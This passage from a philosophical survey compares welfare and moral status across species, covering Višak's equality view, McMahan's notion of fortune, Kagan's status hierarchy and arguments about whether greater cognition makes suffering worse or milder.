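A fixed standard implies that Eileen should refuse the pill, but it creates a difficulty for the equality view. After taking the pill, she could never again score more than a tiny fraction of 1 percent, so she would have a much smaller capacity for welfare than a healthy mouse. If the standard is set by species, a human with a severe cognitive disability from birth could never reach 100 percent either, although an ordinary mouse could. Yet the equality view is supposed to cover every welfare subject, whatever its cognitive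 capacities. Lowering the standard when a being's capacities fall would keep everyone equal, but it would also imply that Eileen should take the pill.

Višak's best option is probably the standard based on inborn potential. All welfare subjects would then start life with the same capacity, and some would lose part of it through injury. She could reasonably say that this is what she means by "fundamentally" equal capacities.

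Improvements are a problem for this standard, as they were for Kagan's retriever. Suppose that a treatment takes Eileen beyond her inborn potential and gives her 100 new desires, each with a strength of 10, and she satisfies half of them. She now has 1,490 units of satisfaction instead of 990, but she could have 1,990.1, so her score drops to about 75 percent. It seems wrong that she should refuse a treatment that gives her about 50 percent more satisfaction and takes nothing away. McMahan accepts a similar result, saying that someone would be worse off if his capacity for well-being rose while his actual state stayed the same. But McMahan is not talking about the person's level of well-being, which by hypothesis has not changed.

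### Being fortunate and being well off

McMahan uses these standards to measure fortune, his term for how well a being is faring compared with some appropriate standard, which he distinguishes from its level of well-being. A dog with a low level of well-being may still be flourishing, while a normal human adult at the same level would be very badly off. If the human in the first example had only 8 units, like the dog, the two would have equal welfare, but the dog would be thriving at 80 percent of its maximum and the human would be in a dreadful state at 8 percent.

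On this diagnosis, the relative scale measures how fortunate a being is, and Višak has mistaken this for how well off it is. Bracke's scores fit the diagnosis, since a farmer wants to know how far a cow falls short of a good life for a cow. The diagnosis also explains much of the equality view's appeal. McMahan mentions a story that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart would not move his cat from his favorite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat. The story is funny because hardly anyone thinks being a cat is a misfortune.

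Višak notes that philosophers commonly connect welfare with pity, envy and sacrifice. We pity those who are doing badly, and people who make a sacrifice reduce their own welfare. Nobody pities a contented mouse for not being a person, which seems to favor the relative scale. But Eileen would make an enormous sacrifice by taking the pill, even though her share of satisfied desires would rise, and this seems to count against that scale. If pity depends on fortune and sacrifice depends on welfare, we can accept both reactions without concluding that the mouse is as well off as a happy person.

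Kevin Wong drew a related distinction between experiential and absolute welfare in a 2016 Princeton thesis. Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, present a formula based on his work that helps show why someone might want both notions. It multiplies a being's capacity for welfare per year by the length of its life and by the share of its capacity that it realizes. Wong noticed that this share resembles McMahan's fortune. If the dog lives for 12 years and the human for 80, the dog's total is 10 × 12 × 0.8, or 96, and the human's is 100 × 80 × 0.4, or 3,200. If experiential welfare corresponds to the share and absolute welfare to the total, the dog does better experientially and the human does better absolutely. The relative scale leaves out capacity per year and length of life, which also determine the total.

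Choosing a standard for fortune is difficult. McMahan admits that comparisons with other people sometimes matter. He is not unfortunate for being unable to walk on walls, because no human can do it, though he might feel unfortunate if many others learned how. A poor American may be unfortunate even if she is better off than nearly everyone who has ever lived. McMahan thinks these judgments depend on the group with which a person identifies, so they don't apply to chimpanzees. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that once McMahan allows such comparisons, he should also allow comparisons with a being's species. McMahan later defended a standard based on intrinsic potential. Smolkin (2018) argues in *Overall Lifelong Fortune* that this standard has many counterexamples and fails for the same basic reason McMahan gave for rejecting the species standard.

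These disputes matter more to someone who thinks welfare is a relative score, because they have to choose the standard before they can know how well off a Superchimp with brain damage is. Philosophers who distinguish fortune from welfare can disagree about whether the Superchimp is unfortunate and still agree about how much good its life contains.

But separating fortune from welfare does not show that a dog has a smaller capacity for welfare than a human. The figures of 10 and 100 units were based on that assumption. Višak finds that neither McMahan's proposal nor Wong's establishes it. Fischer and Timmerman agree that the philosophers she criticizes have mostly assumed the difference view and tried to explain how it could be true, which does not refute the equality view. They accept that nothing they have said rules that view out.

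### Short lives and large numbers

Višak's equality view concerns welfare at a single time, so she must also decide how to compare lives of different lengths. She could measure each life against the natural lifespan of its species. A cat that lives well for 15 years would then do as well as a human who lives equally well for 80. In *Tatjana Višak's "Capacity for Welfare across Species"*, a short commentary on the book, Višak (2023) concedes that people who hold the equality view might find this attractive, because the equality view also relativizes welfare. But she prefers what she calls the total-duration view, on which a longer good life contains more welfare. If the cat and the human both stay at 80 percent of full welfare, the cat accumulates the equivalent of 12 years at full welfare and the human 64. As Faria points out, cats are then worse off than humans. A giant tortoise that stayed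 at 80 percent for 150 years would be better off than both.

A case from McMahan may give a reason to reject measuring welfare against natural lifespan. He imagined farmers who genetically engineer animals to die naturally, in good health, at the age when farmers would otherwise have killed them. Suppose this age is two and ordinary animals of the same kind could live to 20. Measured against natural lifespan, the engineered animal has had a full life and the slaughtered one a tenth of a life, even if their two years were identical. On the total-duration view, they have the same amount of welfare, which fits McMahan's intuition that the engineering would still harm the animals.

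Višak therefore uses a relative scale at each moment and an absolute one across time. This combination is hard to justify, because if twice as many good years contain twice as much welfare, it is unclear why twice as many satisfied desires in the same year do not. Fischer and Timmerman point out that her view can favor a slightly longer life with far fewer and weaker desires. Fifty years with a single faint desire that is always satisfied would score 50, while 49 years with thousands of strong desires, 99 percent of them satisfied, would score about 48.5.

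The total-duration view helps explain the intuition that we should save the human in the lifeboat case. If the human has 40 years left and the dog has 8, and both would live at the same percentage of their capacity for welfare, the human loses five times as much welfare by drowning. Višak accepts that this intuition need not conflict with her view.

The shorter lives of cats raise a problem for egalitarians, who want welfare to be more equal, and for prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping the worse off. Both may have to transfer most of their concern from humans to cats. Višak replies that this would do no good, because nobody can lengthen a cat's natural lifespan. Faria objects that enhancement might one day do so. Even without enhancement, prioritarians could give extra weight to making a cat's 15 years as good as possible, because it will live for so few.

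Insects are a much bigger problem because there are so many of them. Višak considers the objection that a warmer planet might support vast numbers of additional insects. If insects are welfare subjects and each can be as well off as a human at any time, someone who wants to maximize welfare may have a reason to promote climate change. The problem remains even though insects live short lives, because a million insects that each live for a week live for about 19,000 years in total, as long as 240 humans who each live to 80.

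The objection depends on the assumptions that insects are sentient, which Višak doubts, and that creating well-off beings promotes welfare. She rejects the second assumption, following the philosopher Ralf Bader, who holds that existing cannot be better or worse for an individual than never existing. If he is right, we have no reason to create happy insects. Faria adds that most insects would not be happy anyway. Insects produce enormous numbers of offspring, most of which soon starve, freeze, or die from disease or predators. More insects would therefore probably mean more misery, and Bader's view does allow for a reason not to create miserable beings.

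Faria's reply reverses the argument about climate change, but the number of insects matters just as much. If most insect lives are bad, and each insect can be as badly off as a human, their suffering could exceed all human suffering many times over. Bader's view doesn't help with insects that are already alive. Suppose someone could relieve either one human or two insects, all equally far below neutral on the relative scale. If we add up welfare across individuals, the equality view favors relieving the insects, unless welfare matters less when an insect has it. Višak rejects rankings of moral status, so she cannot make that exception. If insects are sentient, she has to accept the result or refuse, as Regan did, to add up losses across individuals.

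## The view that capacities change how much welfare counts, not how much there is

Kagan, unlike Višak, thinks that welfare can matter less when an insect has it. He thinks it may be more important to help one being than another even when both have the same amount of welfare at stake. This claim is independent of his view that people usually have more at stake than animals. Someone could agree with Višak that a mouse can be as well off as a human and still hold that the mouse's welfare counts for less.

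In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan contrasts his position, hierarchy, with unitarianism, the view that every being that counts morally has the same status. A unitarian such as Singer can favor the humans in the lifeboat over the dog only if the humans have more to lose, while a hierarchy theorist can favor them even if the losses are equal.

Kagan suggests multiplying a being's welfare by its moral status. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, illustrates this by setting a person's status at 1 and some animal's at 0.5. If suffering lowers the welfare of each by 10, the person's suffering makes the outcome worse by 10 and the animal's by 5. The multiplier doesn't reduce how much the animal suffers.

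We would have to set an insect's multiplier below 0.5 to favor one human over two equally miserable insects in this way, and below one in a million to favor one human over a million of them. Kagan offers no such figures, but he guesses that there are about half a dozen levels of status, with persons at the top. As an illustration, he puts great apes and dolphins just below persons, followed by dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish and most birds, and finally insects. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* points out that we would also need to know how far apart the levels are. A top level worth twice the next one has very different consequences from one worth ten times as much.

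Kagan worries that people will take his view as a defense of how we treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror. Multiplying an animal's welfare by 0.5 would not justify that treatment. If a pig's suffering on a factory farm amounts to −100, it still counts as −50, which outweighs the pleasure anyone gets from eating bacon.

### Why animals might count for less

Kagan's general argument is that the features that make a being count morally at all come in degrees, and that, unless something prevents it, we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, identifies the features Kagan means as sentience (here, the ability to feel pleasure and pain) and agency, which requires at least minimal preferences about how one's life goes. Either is enough for a being to count.

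The second step is weaker than the first. The right to vote depends on age, which comes in degrees, but a ninety-year-old doesn't get more votes than a twenty-year-old. Kagan allows such exceptions if there is a special explanation, and a unitarian can offer one for sentience. A being that can feel more pain than another can already have more at stake, and this gives us no reason to give each unit of its pain more weight.

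Kagan therefore relies heavily on cases. In one, a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, and he thinks it is more important to relieve the human's. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees about whom to treat, but for a different reason. People with toothache can't work, study or enjoy their friends' company properly, so the human has more welfare at stake even though the pain is the same. In Lloyd's alternative case, a human and a dog each stub a toe while walking along, doing nothing in particular. Neither expected the pain, which soon fades, and both forget it at once. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally, and that if the dog's were slightly worse, it would be the one to prevent.

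This is a better test of Kagan's view, because it removes most of what the human would otherwise lose. But Lloyd admits that a hierarchy theorist could accept his verdict by saying that status matters only for serious harms. He suggests the formula (1 + ε)^(mh) for the badness of a harm, where h is its severity, m is the sufferer's status and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01, and m is 2 for the human and 1 for the dog, a stubbed toe with a severity of 1 has a badness of about 1.02 for the human and 1.01 for the dog. An agony with a severity of 100 has a badness of about 7.3 for the human and 2.7 for the dog.

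However, the formula gives a harm of zero a score of 1. If we subtract that 1, as we presumably should, the human's stubbed toe counts about twice as much as the dog's after all. A hierarchy theorist who wants to agree with Lloyd would do better to say that status makes no difference below some level of severity, though Lloyd considers that ad hoc.

According to Ouyang, Kagan's strongest argument concerns distribution. If most animals are much worse off than most humans and have the same moral status, egalitarianism and prioritarianism may require us to spend most of our resources on animals. Kagan finds this absurd. He thinks the same problem arises for people who want everyone to have enough and for people who want welfare to match desert. He proposes to solve it by holding that animals have a lower status than humans.

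A modest difference in status might not stop prioritarianism from favoring mice over people. Suppose that a person has 60 units of welfare and a mouse has 5, and that a prioritarian weights each extra unit in inverse proportion to the recipient's current welfare. A unit for the mouse then counts twelve times as much as a unit for the person. If we also multiply the mouse's welfare by 0.5, it still counts six times as much, and the multiplier would have to be below one-twelfth to favor the person. Kagan could avoid this by giving animals much weaker claims to resources, but he would then need a reason for making them so weak other than our reluctance to give resources to mice.

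Ouyang suspects that this reluctance is a bias of the powerful. An ancient Chinese emperor would have found it absurd to give away most of his wealth to ordinary people, and humans have far more power over animals than emperors had over their subjects. Unlike animals, subjects could also petition or revolt. The book chapter *Moral Status* similarly argues that people have a conflict of interest, since they judge whether animals count for less and benefit if the answer is yes. A self-serving belief can be true, but people's belief that animals count for less is poor evidence for hierarchy unless something else supports it.

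### A being that lives only in the moment

To find that support, McMahan imagines an extreme case, a being that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. He calls it an unconnected individual because nothing in its mind links it to its past or future. Some very simple animals may be like this, but his argument requires only that such a being is possible.

An unconnected individual has no time-relative interest in staying alive. McMahan thinks it is replaceable in Singer's sense, since an exact copy could take its place with no loss, and he concludes that it does not matter in itself. But its pain matters, and we have a reason to stop the pain for its sake, which is never true of a plant. In McMahan's terms, it has moral standing but no moral status. (Kagan uses the words differently and would give any being that counts at all some status.)

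McMahan finds it hard to believe that we have no more reason to spare a person suffering than to spare an unconnected individual the same amount. He sees an unconnected individual as little more than the place where the pain occurs, while a person also matters as an individual. So he thinks the badness of the suffering and the person's status each give us a reason not to make a person suffer.

This gives him a variant of Kagan's multiplier in which status can only add weight. Suppose a person's suffering would be −90 and an unconnected individual's −100. The unconnected individual has no status, so its suffering counts as −100. If the person's status doubles our reason to help, the person's suffering counts as −180, and we should help the person.

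McMahan suspects that adding the two reasons is more plausible than multiplying. But the reason that comes from status has to grow with the suffering. If a person's status always added 50, a pinprick of −1 would count as −51, and preventing it would be more important than sparing an unconnected individual a suffering of −50. If the reason grows in exact proportion to the suffering, adding gives the same results as multiplying.

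McMahan sees one advantage over Kagan's version: no one's suffering counts for less than how bad it is for the sufferer. He concedes that Kagan could gain the same advantage by giving unconnected individuals a multiplier of 1, persons 2, and most animals something in between. In a choice between two sufferers, only the ratio matters, and 2 to 1 is the same as 1 to 0.5. The scale matters when we weigh suffering against something that has no multiplier, such as a promise. Suppose keeping a promise has a weight of 7 and breaking it would spare an animal 10 units of pain. At a multiplier of 0.5, the pain counts for 5 and we should keep the promise, but at 1 it counts for 10 and we should break it.

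The case gives weaker support for unequal weights if we can't imagine the two pains as equal. A person feels a long pain as long, whereas a being with no memory has only one moment of pain after another. Someone who thinks this being's suffering matters less may be imagining less suffering. Even if McMahan is right about unconnected individuals, it doesn't follow that a cow's pain matters less than a person's. He considers the possibility that status affects how much suffering matters only at the very bottom of the scale, and that equal pains matter equally above that point.

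### Killing a pig and relieving its pain

McMahan thinks differences in status are much easier to see in cases of killing. In his example, a twenty-year-old will die without an organ transplant in the next twelve hours. Surgeons could take the organ from a young pig that would otherwise live another ten years. The only other source is a terminally ill patient who has a few days left and no friends, relatives or important projects, but refuses to be killed. The transplant is slightly more likely to succeed with the patient's organ. Even so, McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig.

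He designed the case so that the patient's interest in living cannot explain this verdict. Suppose that a year of the pig's life is worth 2.5 units and that its average link to its future is 0.3, the figures used earlier for a dog. Its stake in ten more years is then 7.5 units. If the patient has three days left, valued at 5 units a year, and a complete link to his future, his stake is about 0.04 units, less than 1/180 of the pig's.

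A multiplier would therefore have to be above 180 to favor the patient. If a multiplier that large applied to suffering, curing a person's mild headache would be more important than relieving a pig of pain a hundred times worse. McMahan doesn't believe this. On his account, killing a person without consent is wrong mainly because it violates the respect the person is owed, and this wrong is not proportionally smaller when the person has less time left. Most people think it is as wrong to murder someone of fifty as someone of thirty, although the younger victim usually loses far more. By contrast, making someone suffer intensely for twenty hours is obviously much worse than doing so for ten seconds.

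A case Lloyd takes from Kagan's book shows even more clearly why a multiplier on welfare isn't enough. Many people think that surgeons may not kill one healthy human and use the organs to save five others, but that they may do this with rabbits. In each case all six individuals have the same status, so the multiplier cancels out and five lives outweigh one. Status can explain the difference only if it affects the strength of a being's right not to be harmed. Lloyd describes a rule that forbids harming a being unless the benefit is at least m times the harm, where m rises with the being's status. If m is 3 for rabbits and 1,000 for humans, the rule permits killing one rabbit to save five but forbids killing one human to save five.

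If rights can protect some beings from being sacrificed for others, it is not obvious that their welfare must also count for more. *Moral Status* defends a view on which comparable interests count equally, but a being that understands its life as a continuing story has a right not to be sacrificed for a larger total benefit. Beings with some awareness of themselves over time have weaker rights, and those with none have no rights, although their pain still counts in full. On this view, the dying patient's right protects him from the surgeons even if his pain matters no more than the pig's.

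The philosopher James Rachels denied that there is any such thing as moral standing in general. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* describes his view that different features matter for different kinds of treatment. For example, a being that can feel pain has a claim not to be tortured, and an autonomous being has a claim not to be coerced. A single multiplier would hide these differences. Kagan grants that ranking status along one dimension may someday prove too simple, but thinks it is justified for now.

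Singer sums up equal consideration of suffering as "pain is pain". David DeGrazia asks how intelligence or sensitivity could be relevant to how much a given amount of pain matters. Both are talking about equal amounts of pain, so they can accept that intelligence sometimes makes an injury worse.

Kagan replies that the importance of suffering doesn't depend only on how bad it is for the sufferer. Many people think it matters less if the sufferer deserves it, and more if the sufferer is already badly off. If facts like these can change the importance of a pain, DeGrazia can't assume that facts about capacities never do. This is a fair reply to the slogan, but it doesn't answer DeGrazia's question. We can see why it might be fairer to help someone who is worse off through no fault of their own. Lloyd thinks many people, even some initially attracted to hierarchy, will be less comfortable with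 the idea that the sufferer's capacities matter in the same way.

McMahan is drawn to Singer's view when he thinks about his own worst pain, which came from kidney stones and was so severe that he could hardly think. He supposes that a dog or a chimpanzee could have almost exactly the same experience. If a stranger who could relieve either him or the animal tossed a coin and relieved the animal, McMahan would complain that the stranger should have shown some partiality to a fellow person, and that the pain was keeping McMahan from more good things than the animal was missing. But he doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status.

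The case is persuasive because the pain keeps McMahan from using the abilities that are supposed to give him that status. A hierarchy theorist could answer that he still has those abilities while in agony, just as he does while asleep. That seems right, but it makes it harder to see why abilities he can't use at the moment should make the agony matter more.

McMahan nevertheless finds it hard to say that status matters to killing but not to suffering. Suffering is bad in itself, while death is bad mainly because it prevents further good life. It would be strange if a being's status strengthened our reasons not to deprive it of good things but not our reasons to avoid making it suffer. McMahan rejects the reply that killing is special because it destroys the being that has the status. If someone faces only misery and doesn't object to dying, death may be good for them and no offense against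 their status, so destruction alone can't explain the difference.

A defender of equal weights can also reply that if killing is especially wrong because it overrides the victim's will, we should expect status to matter more for killing than for pain. Status would also matter when pain is inflicted on someone who refuses it, but not when a stranger is deciding which of two patients with kidney stones to treat first.

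McMahan ends up inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person, but he can't believe it matters much less. He thinks status counts more heavily against killing than against causing suffering, and admits to an uncomfortable sense that "much remains to be understood".

### Counting one capacity twice

Kagan thinks that greater capacities give people more welfare to lose and also make each unit they lose count for more. Suppose a dog loses 10 units of welfare from an injury, and a human loses 20 from the same injury because of the human's greater capacities. If both have the same status, the human's injury matters twice as much. If the same capacities also give the human a status of 1 and the dog has a status of 0.5, the losses weighted by status are 20 and 5, so the human's injury matters four times as much.

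If one being's capacities were ten times greater than another's, and both the size of a harm and its weight rose in proportion, the harm would count a hundred times as much. For death, the same advantage can be counted a third time. In the earlier comparison between a human and a dog, the human's richer mind doubled both the value of each year and the strength of the link to it. Doubling the human's status as well would make the human's stake eight times the dog's, before counting the human's longer life.

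Sebo objects to this in his review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*. He thinks we may have reason to favor a human who has more welfare at stake than a mouse, but we should not then favor the human again by giving that welfare more weight. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* makes a similar point about whole lives. A life that contains more good is already more valuable, and it isn't clear why that should give it extra value.

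Kagan replies that status depends on the capacities themselves. More advanced capacities make more valuable lives possible and also give a being higher status, and counting both effects is not wrong in principle. Similarly, a larger hailstone is heavier and also falls faster, and someone who uses both facts to predict the damage to a roof isn't counting its size twice.

With hailstones, though, we can measure weight and speed separately. To show that capacities have a second effect, Kagan needs cases in which the same amount of welfare is at stake, such as the stubbed toes. The objection is therefore strongest against people who say we prefer to save the human in the lifeboat because the human would lose more, and then cite the same preference as proof that humans have a higher status.

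This objection also applies more strongly to one part of Kagan's theory than to the rest. According to Sebo's review, Kagan lists both capacity for well-being and agency among the things that raise a being's status. It is hard to see what counting capacity for well-being adds, because a being with a greater capacity can already gain and lose more. Agency is more promising, since a being might be very good at making plans without being able to feel more pleasure or pain. But status based on agency gives us a better reason to respect a being's choices than to treat its toothache before another being's.

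### Having a level of welfare

Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, argues that capacity for welfare isn't what makes a being count at all, which is a separate question from whether it makes a being count for more. He uses "moral status" to mean counting at all, which Kagan calls standing. He believes that all and only conscious beings count, and asks why consciousness has this role.

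One possible answer is that consciousness is valuable to the being that has it. Van der Deijl describes a being called Peaks, whose wonderful and terrible experiences exactly cancel out. Consciousness has no overall value to Peaks, but Peaks obviously counts.

The more common answer is that conscious beings have the capacity for welfare. Against this, he imagines Constanze, whose illness leaves her conscious but stuck in a state that is neither good nor bad for her. A treatment would let her enjoy things again. If only beings with an immediate capacity for welfare count, Constanze doesn't, and we have no reason to treat her for her own sake. If it is enough that she could regain the capacity, a frozen embryo also counts, because it could develop into someone who enjoys life, and so does a computer that engineers might someday make conscious.

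A defender of capacities could say that Constanze differs from the embryo because her brain still contains the parts that produce good and bad experiences. Van der Deijl replies with the case of El, who must stay conscious during an operation. One drug would suppress the brain centers that make experiences feel good or bad. A safer procedure would remove those centers and put them back unchanged afterward. El's experience would be the same either way. If status depended on having those centers, El would lose it during the second procedure but not the first, which seems arbitrary.

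Van der Deijl proposes instead that a being counts because it has a level of welfare. Constanze's level is zero, which is still a level, just as zero degrees is still a temperature, whereas a rock has no level. To support this, he compares two ways of creating a life with mostly good experiences. We could give a module to a robot that isn't conscious, or a therapy to a conscious being that has never had a good or bad experience. He thinks choosing the robot would be unfair to the conscious being, because that being is already there to benefit and the robot is not.

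Someone could object that this verdict depends on the therapy. If nothing could ever make such a being's life better or worse, its welfare level would always be zero, and it is hard to see what we could do for its sake. Van der Deijl can reply that the being would still count, even though we couldn't help it. But it is much less obvious that we would be ignoring anyone's interests if we left it out.

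If van der Deijl is right, the first step of Kagan's general argument fails for sentience, because the feature that makes a being count doesn't come in degrees. Levels of welfare can be higher or lower, but a being either has a level or has none. Kagan could still base differences in status on agency, and van der Deijl does not argue that all beings that count must count equally.

Constanze's case is also a problem for anyone who thinks the weight of a being's welfare depends on its present capacity for welfare. Suppose the treatment would raise her welfare from 0 to 50, but her illness has reduced her status to 0.1. Her recovery would then count as a gain of only 5, discounted because of the illness that the treatment cures. Kagan can avoid this result because he thinks capacities a being could have had, or may have later, also raise its status.

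## Whether greater cognition makes suffering worse, milder or only more varied

Someone who agrees with Singer that equal suffering matters equally still has to find out how much each being suffers. Singer and Vallentyne think greater cognitive capacities can make suffering worse. Other philosophers think these capacities reduce our suffering, so an animal with the same injury suffers more than we do.

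Both sides often fail to distinguish the intensity of a given pain, the range of intensities a being can feel, and the number of kinds of suffering it can feel, which can vary independently. Suppose a burn causes a dog 30 units of suffering and a human only 20, because the human knows it will soon heal. The worst possible agony might still reach 100 for each. The human, unlike the dog, might also feel shame, regret and homesickness, though none of these ever exceeds 60.

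The range of good and bad feeling an animal usually experiences may also be narrower than the range it is capable of. In Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, Jason Schukraft gives an example in which pigs and chickens can both reach −100 and +100, but pigs usually vary between −90 and +90 and chickens only between −10 and +10. If moving an animal one point costs ten times as much outside its usual range as within it, a charity that looked only at the possible range might divide its money equally when it should usually help the pigs.

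### How thought can add to suffering

In Singer's best-known example, scientists kidnap adults at random from public parks for painful experiments, and people who enjoy walking in parks become afraid of going there. Animals would have no such fear, so the same experiments on them would cause less suffering. The extra suffering comes from this fear, and most of the people who feel it would never be kidnapped. The example therefore doesn't show that the experiments themselves would hurt a person more than an animal.

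He also gives an example in which less understanding makes suffering worse. An army can explain to its prisoners that it will not harm them and will release them after the war, but nobody can explain this to a wild animal. The animal cannot tell an attempt to capture it from an attempt to kill it, so both terrify it equally.

Dread can also make the pain itself worse. Rethink Priorities reports that in people, expecting a stressful event can cause enough anxiety to increase sensitivity to pain. A person can also brood over what a pain means, for example if they take an ache in the leg for a tumor. Someone with migraines may dread the next one on days when nothing hurts.

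Humiliation and a sense of injustice may have a similar effect. People judge pains to be more severe when they think them unfair, but researchers have not established whether unfairness makes pain feel worse or severe pain makes people more inclined to think that life has treated them unfairly. Shame seems to require some idea of how one looks to others, though the primatologist Frans de Waal thinks other primates have its basic ingredients. An ashamed person's hunched posture and lowered eyes resemble a submissive monkey's behavior.

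Pain can also bring grief over lost plans. A pianist who breaks a hand may mourn her career long after the bone has healed, while a dog with a broken paw has no career to mourn. Faunalytics' *Animal Suffering* summarizes a proposal that suffering is the experience of one's life going badly and is tied to the loss of one's central projects. Whether a dog suffers in this sense depends on whether it has such projects, but it could be in agony either way.

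McMahan describes three ways intelligence can affect how bad suffering is. Suffering interrupts whatever the sufferer would otherwise be doing, and a person usually loses more from this than an animal does, because people get so much of their well-being from what they do. Suffering can also damage the rest of a life, as sexual abuse in childhood sometimes does. Understanding what causes a pain, and whether it will get better, can make the suffering greater or smaller.

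Only understanding affects how much a being suffers at the time. If a toothache causes a person and a dog 10 units of suffering each, and also keeps the person from 6 units of enjoyment and the dog from 1, the person is worse off by 16 units and the dog by 11, but they suffer equally. McMahan calls all three effects extrinsic and sets them aside, because he is asking whether equal suffering matters equally.

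Animals can also suffer lasting damage. Rat pups that grow up alone remain aggressive, inflexible and afraid of new things. Some researchers think that fear of predators commonly causes symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder in wild mammals and birds. McMahan accepts that suffering can harm an animal's later life, but he thinks it usually does less harm than it would to a person's, because animals live shorter lives and cannot reach such high levels of well-being. Višak would deny the second reason.

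### Why pain might be worse for animals

Akhtar (2012) argues in *Animal Pain and Welfare* that pain of at least moderate severity is worse for animals because they lack self-awareness and a sense of past and future, though people often infer the opposite from the same premise. Her main reason is that people can weigh a pain against their later interests and accept it for the sake of something they want more. A person in pain can also remember feeling well, expect the pain to stop, and think about something else, while an animal with little sense of time can do none of this.

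Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, argued that, other things being equal, it is worse to cause an animal pain than an adult human. The adult can think about what lies beyond the pain, but "there is nothing for the animal but the pain itself". She thought the same was true of a human baby. The philosopher Bernard Rollin also argued that pain may be worse for animals, because they cannot weigh a future benefit against their present misery. A dog recovering from an operation does not know it has gained several years of life. Woolfe (2018), in *Animals May Experience Pain More Intensely Than Humans*, quotes Rollin's remark that "their whole universe is pain".

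Rollin's argument and Akhtar's main one concern whether a pain is worth enduring, not how much it hurts. Suppose a vaccination causes 5 units of pain and prevents an illness that would cause 50. It spares a person and a dog the same net 45 units, and the person's knowledge of this doesn't change how painful the injection or the illness would be. But the knowledge could make the person better off in other ways, such as by sparing them the alarm and sense of betrayal that a dog may feel at the vet. And if welfare depends on what a being wants overall, a pain it accepts willingly may lower its welfare less than an equally intense pain it desperately wants to escape.

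The argument about comfort also has a gap, because the thought that a pain will end mainly relieves someone who might otherwise fear that it won't. A being with no idea of the future has no such fear, so it loses little by lacking the comforting thought. Distraction is a better argument for Akhtar's view, because it can relieve pain even in someone who isn't afraid. A person can forget a sore leg while watching a soccer match, but an animal that cannot direct its attention may be unable to relieve its pain this way.

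Rethink Priorities cites a 2018 study by Bjekić and colleagues, which found that people who are better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli tend to be less sensitive to pain in experiments. This is only a correlation, and the ability may not be uniquely human, since other primates seem able to redirect their attention deliberately and rodents may be too.

Whether foresight helps or hurts also depends on the kind of pain. The veterinary ethicist James Yeates argues that animals capable of forming beliefs about their pain may benefit when it is predictable, controllable and temporary, but may suffer more when it is none of these. Akhtar's argument is therefore much stronger for something like a minor operation than for months in a crate, where a human would know that the next day will be no better and a pig perhaps would not.

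Akhtar speculates that beings with only a rudimentary sense of self and time may be worst off, because they might know enough to dread a pain but not enough to take comfort in its ending. Suppose an injury causes 50 units of suffering, dread adds 15, and the ability to look past the pain removes 30. A being with no foresight then suffers 50 units, one with a little foresight 65, and one with a great deal 35. If Akhtar is right, greater cognition can make pain worse up to a point and milder beyond it. Many birds and mammals might be in the middle group, but nobody knows which.

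These effects probably matter least in the worst pain. Someone in pain as overwhelming as that of McMahan's kidney stones can't find comfort in thinking about the future, and presumably can't worry much about it either.

### Rakover's rats

*Animals Suffer Too* (Rakover 2019) argues, in reply to Akhtar, that animals remember and anticipate more than she allows. A neighbor's dog once ran ahead of Rakover to an elevator, kept looking back to check that he was following, rode up with him and went home. Rakover thinks the dog remembered that people from the building use the elevator and expected him to do the same. His cat Max scratched the edge of his armchair to get him to pet it, having learned over the years that this worked.

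He also describes an experiment that he published in 1975. Rakover gave rats electric shocks in one box while a light was on, and they learned to fear the light. The strength of the shock varied between groups of rats. He then put each rat in a second box, opened a hatch to the first one and switched on the light there. He gave the rat a weak shock in the second box and increased it in steps of 0.1 milliamps until the rat went back through the hatch. The first box no longer gave shocks, but the rat had no way of knowing this.

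The rats went back when the current reached about 23 percent of the original shock. A rat that had received 2 milliamps, for example, would put up with about 0.46 milliamps before facing the light. Rakover considers this rational. A rat that went back before feeling any pain would have learned nothing from the first shock, and one that put up with more than 2 milliamps would be enduring a stronger shock to avoid the box than it had ever received there.

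He argues that people often do worse by this standard. Some put off seeing a dentist until they are in far more pain than the treatment would have caused, and others keep falling in love with the wrong kind of person. He blames our higher cognitive processes, which produce beliefs and values that can even lead people to sacrifice their lives. He grants that the same processes also relieve a great deal of suffering.

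The experiment shows that rats can suffer from fear as well as from present pain. This is a good reply to the view that animals feel only the pain itself, but a weaker reply to Akhtar. A light that came with shocks can frighten a rat even if the rat doesn't imagine a later shock, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a rat can comfort itself with the thought that a shock will end. Rats may even be the beings that Akhtar thinks are worst off, with enough foresight to be afraid but too little to take comfort in expecting the pain to end.

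The comparison with people is also uneven, because Rakover did not put people through the same procedure. Anything between no pain and the full original shock counts as rational for a rat, and by that standard many people who dislike dentists would count as rational too. Rakover accepts that behaving rationally is different from suffering less, and says there is no standard for comparing the suffering that thought adds in humans with what it adds in animals.

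### How strong a pain needs to be

Another argument that simpler animals feel more pain is based on pain's role in teaching animals what to avoid. If a clever animal can learn from mild pain, a slower learner may need stronger pain. Evolution might therefore have given less intelligent animals more intense pain.

Rethink Priorities considers this conjecture entirely speculative, because learning may depend more on how regularly pain follows an action than on how strong the pain is. If a quick learner needs five stings of intensity 4 to avoid wasps, a slow learner might need five stings of intensity 8 or ten of intensity 4. In either case the slow learner feels twice as much pain in total as the quick learner, but each sting hurts more only in the first case.

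Another evolutionary argument leads to the opposite conclusion for some of the same animals. Short-lived animals have little time to use what they learn, so some researchers suspect that they are less sensitive to pain. Many insects probably learn slowly and certainly die young, so the two arguments together give little indication of how sensitive they are. Sociality could also matter. Finlay and Syal propose that, because visible distress brings help, humans came to feel pain at things that don't hurt other primates. If they are right, humans may feel more pain than solitary animals do, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

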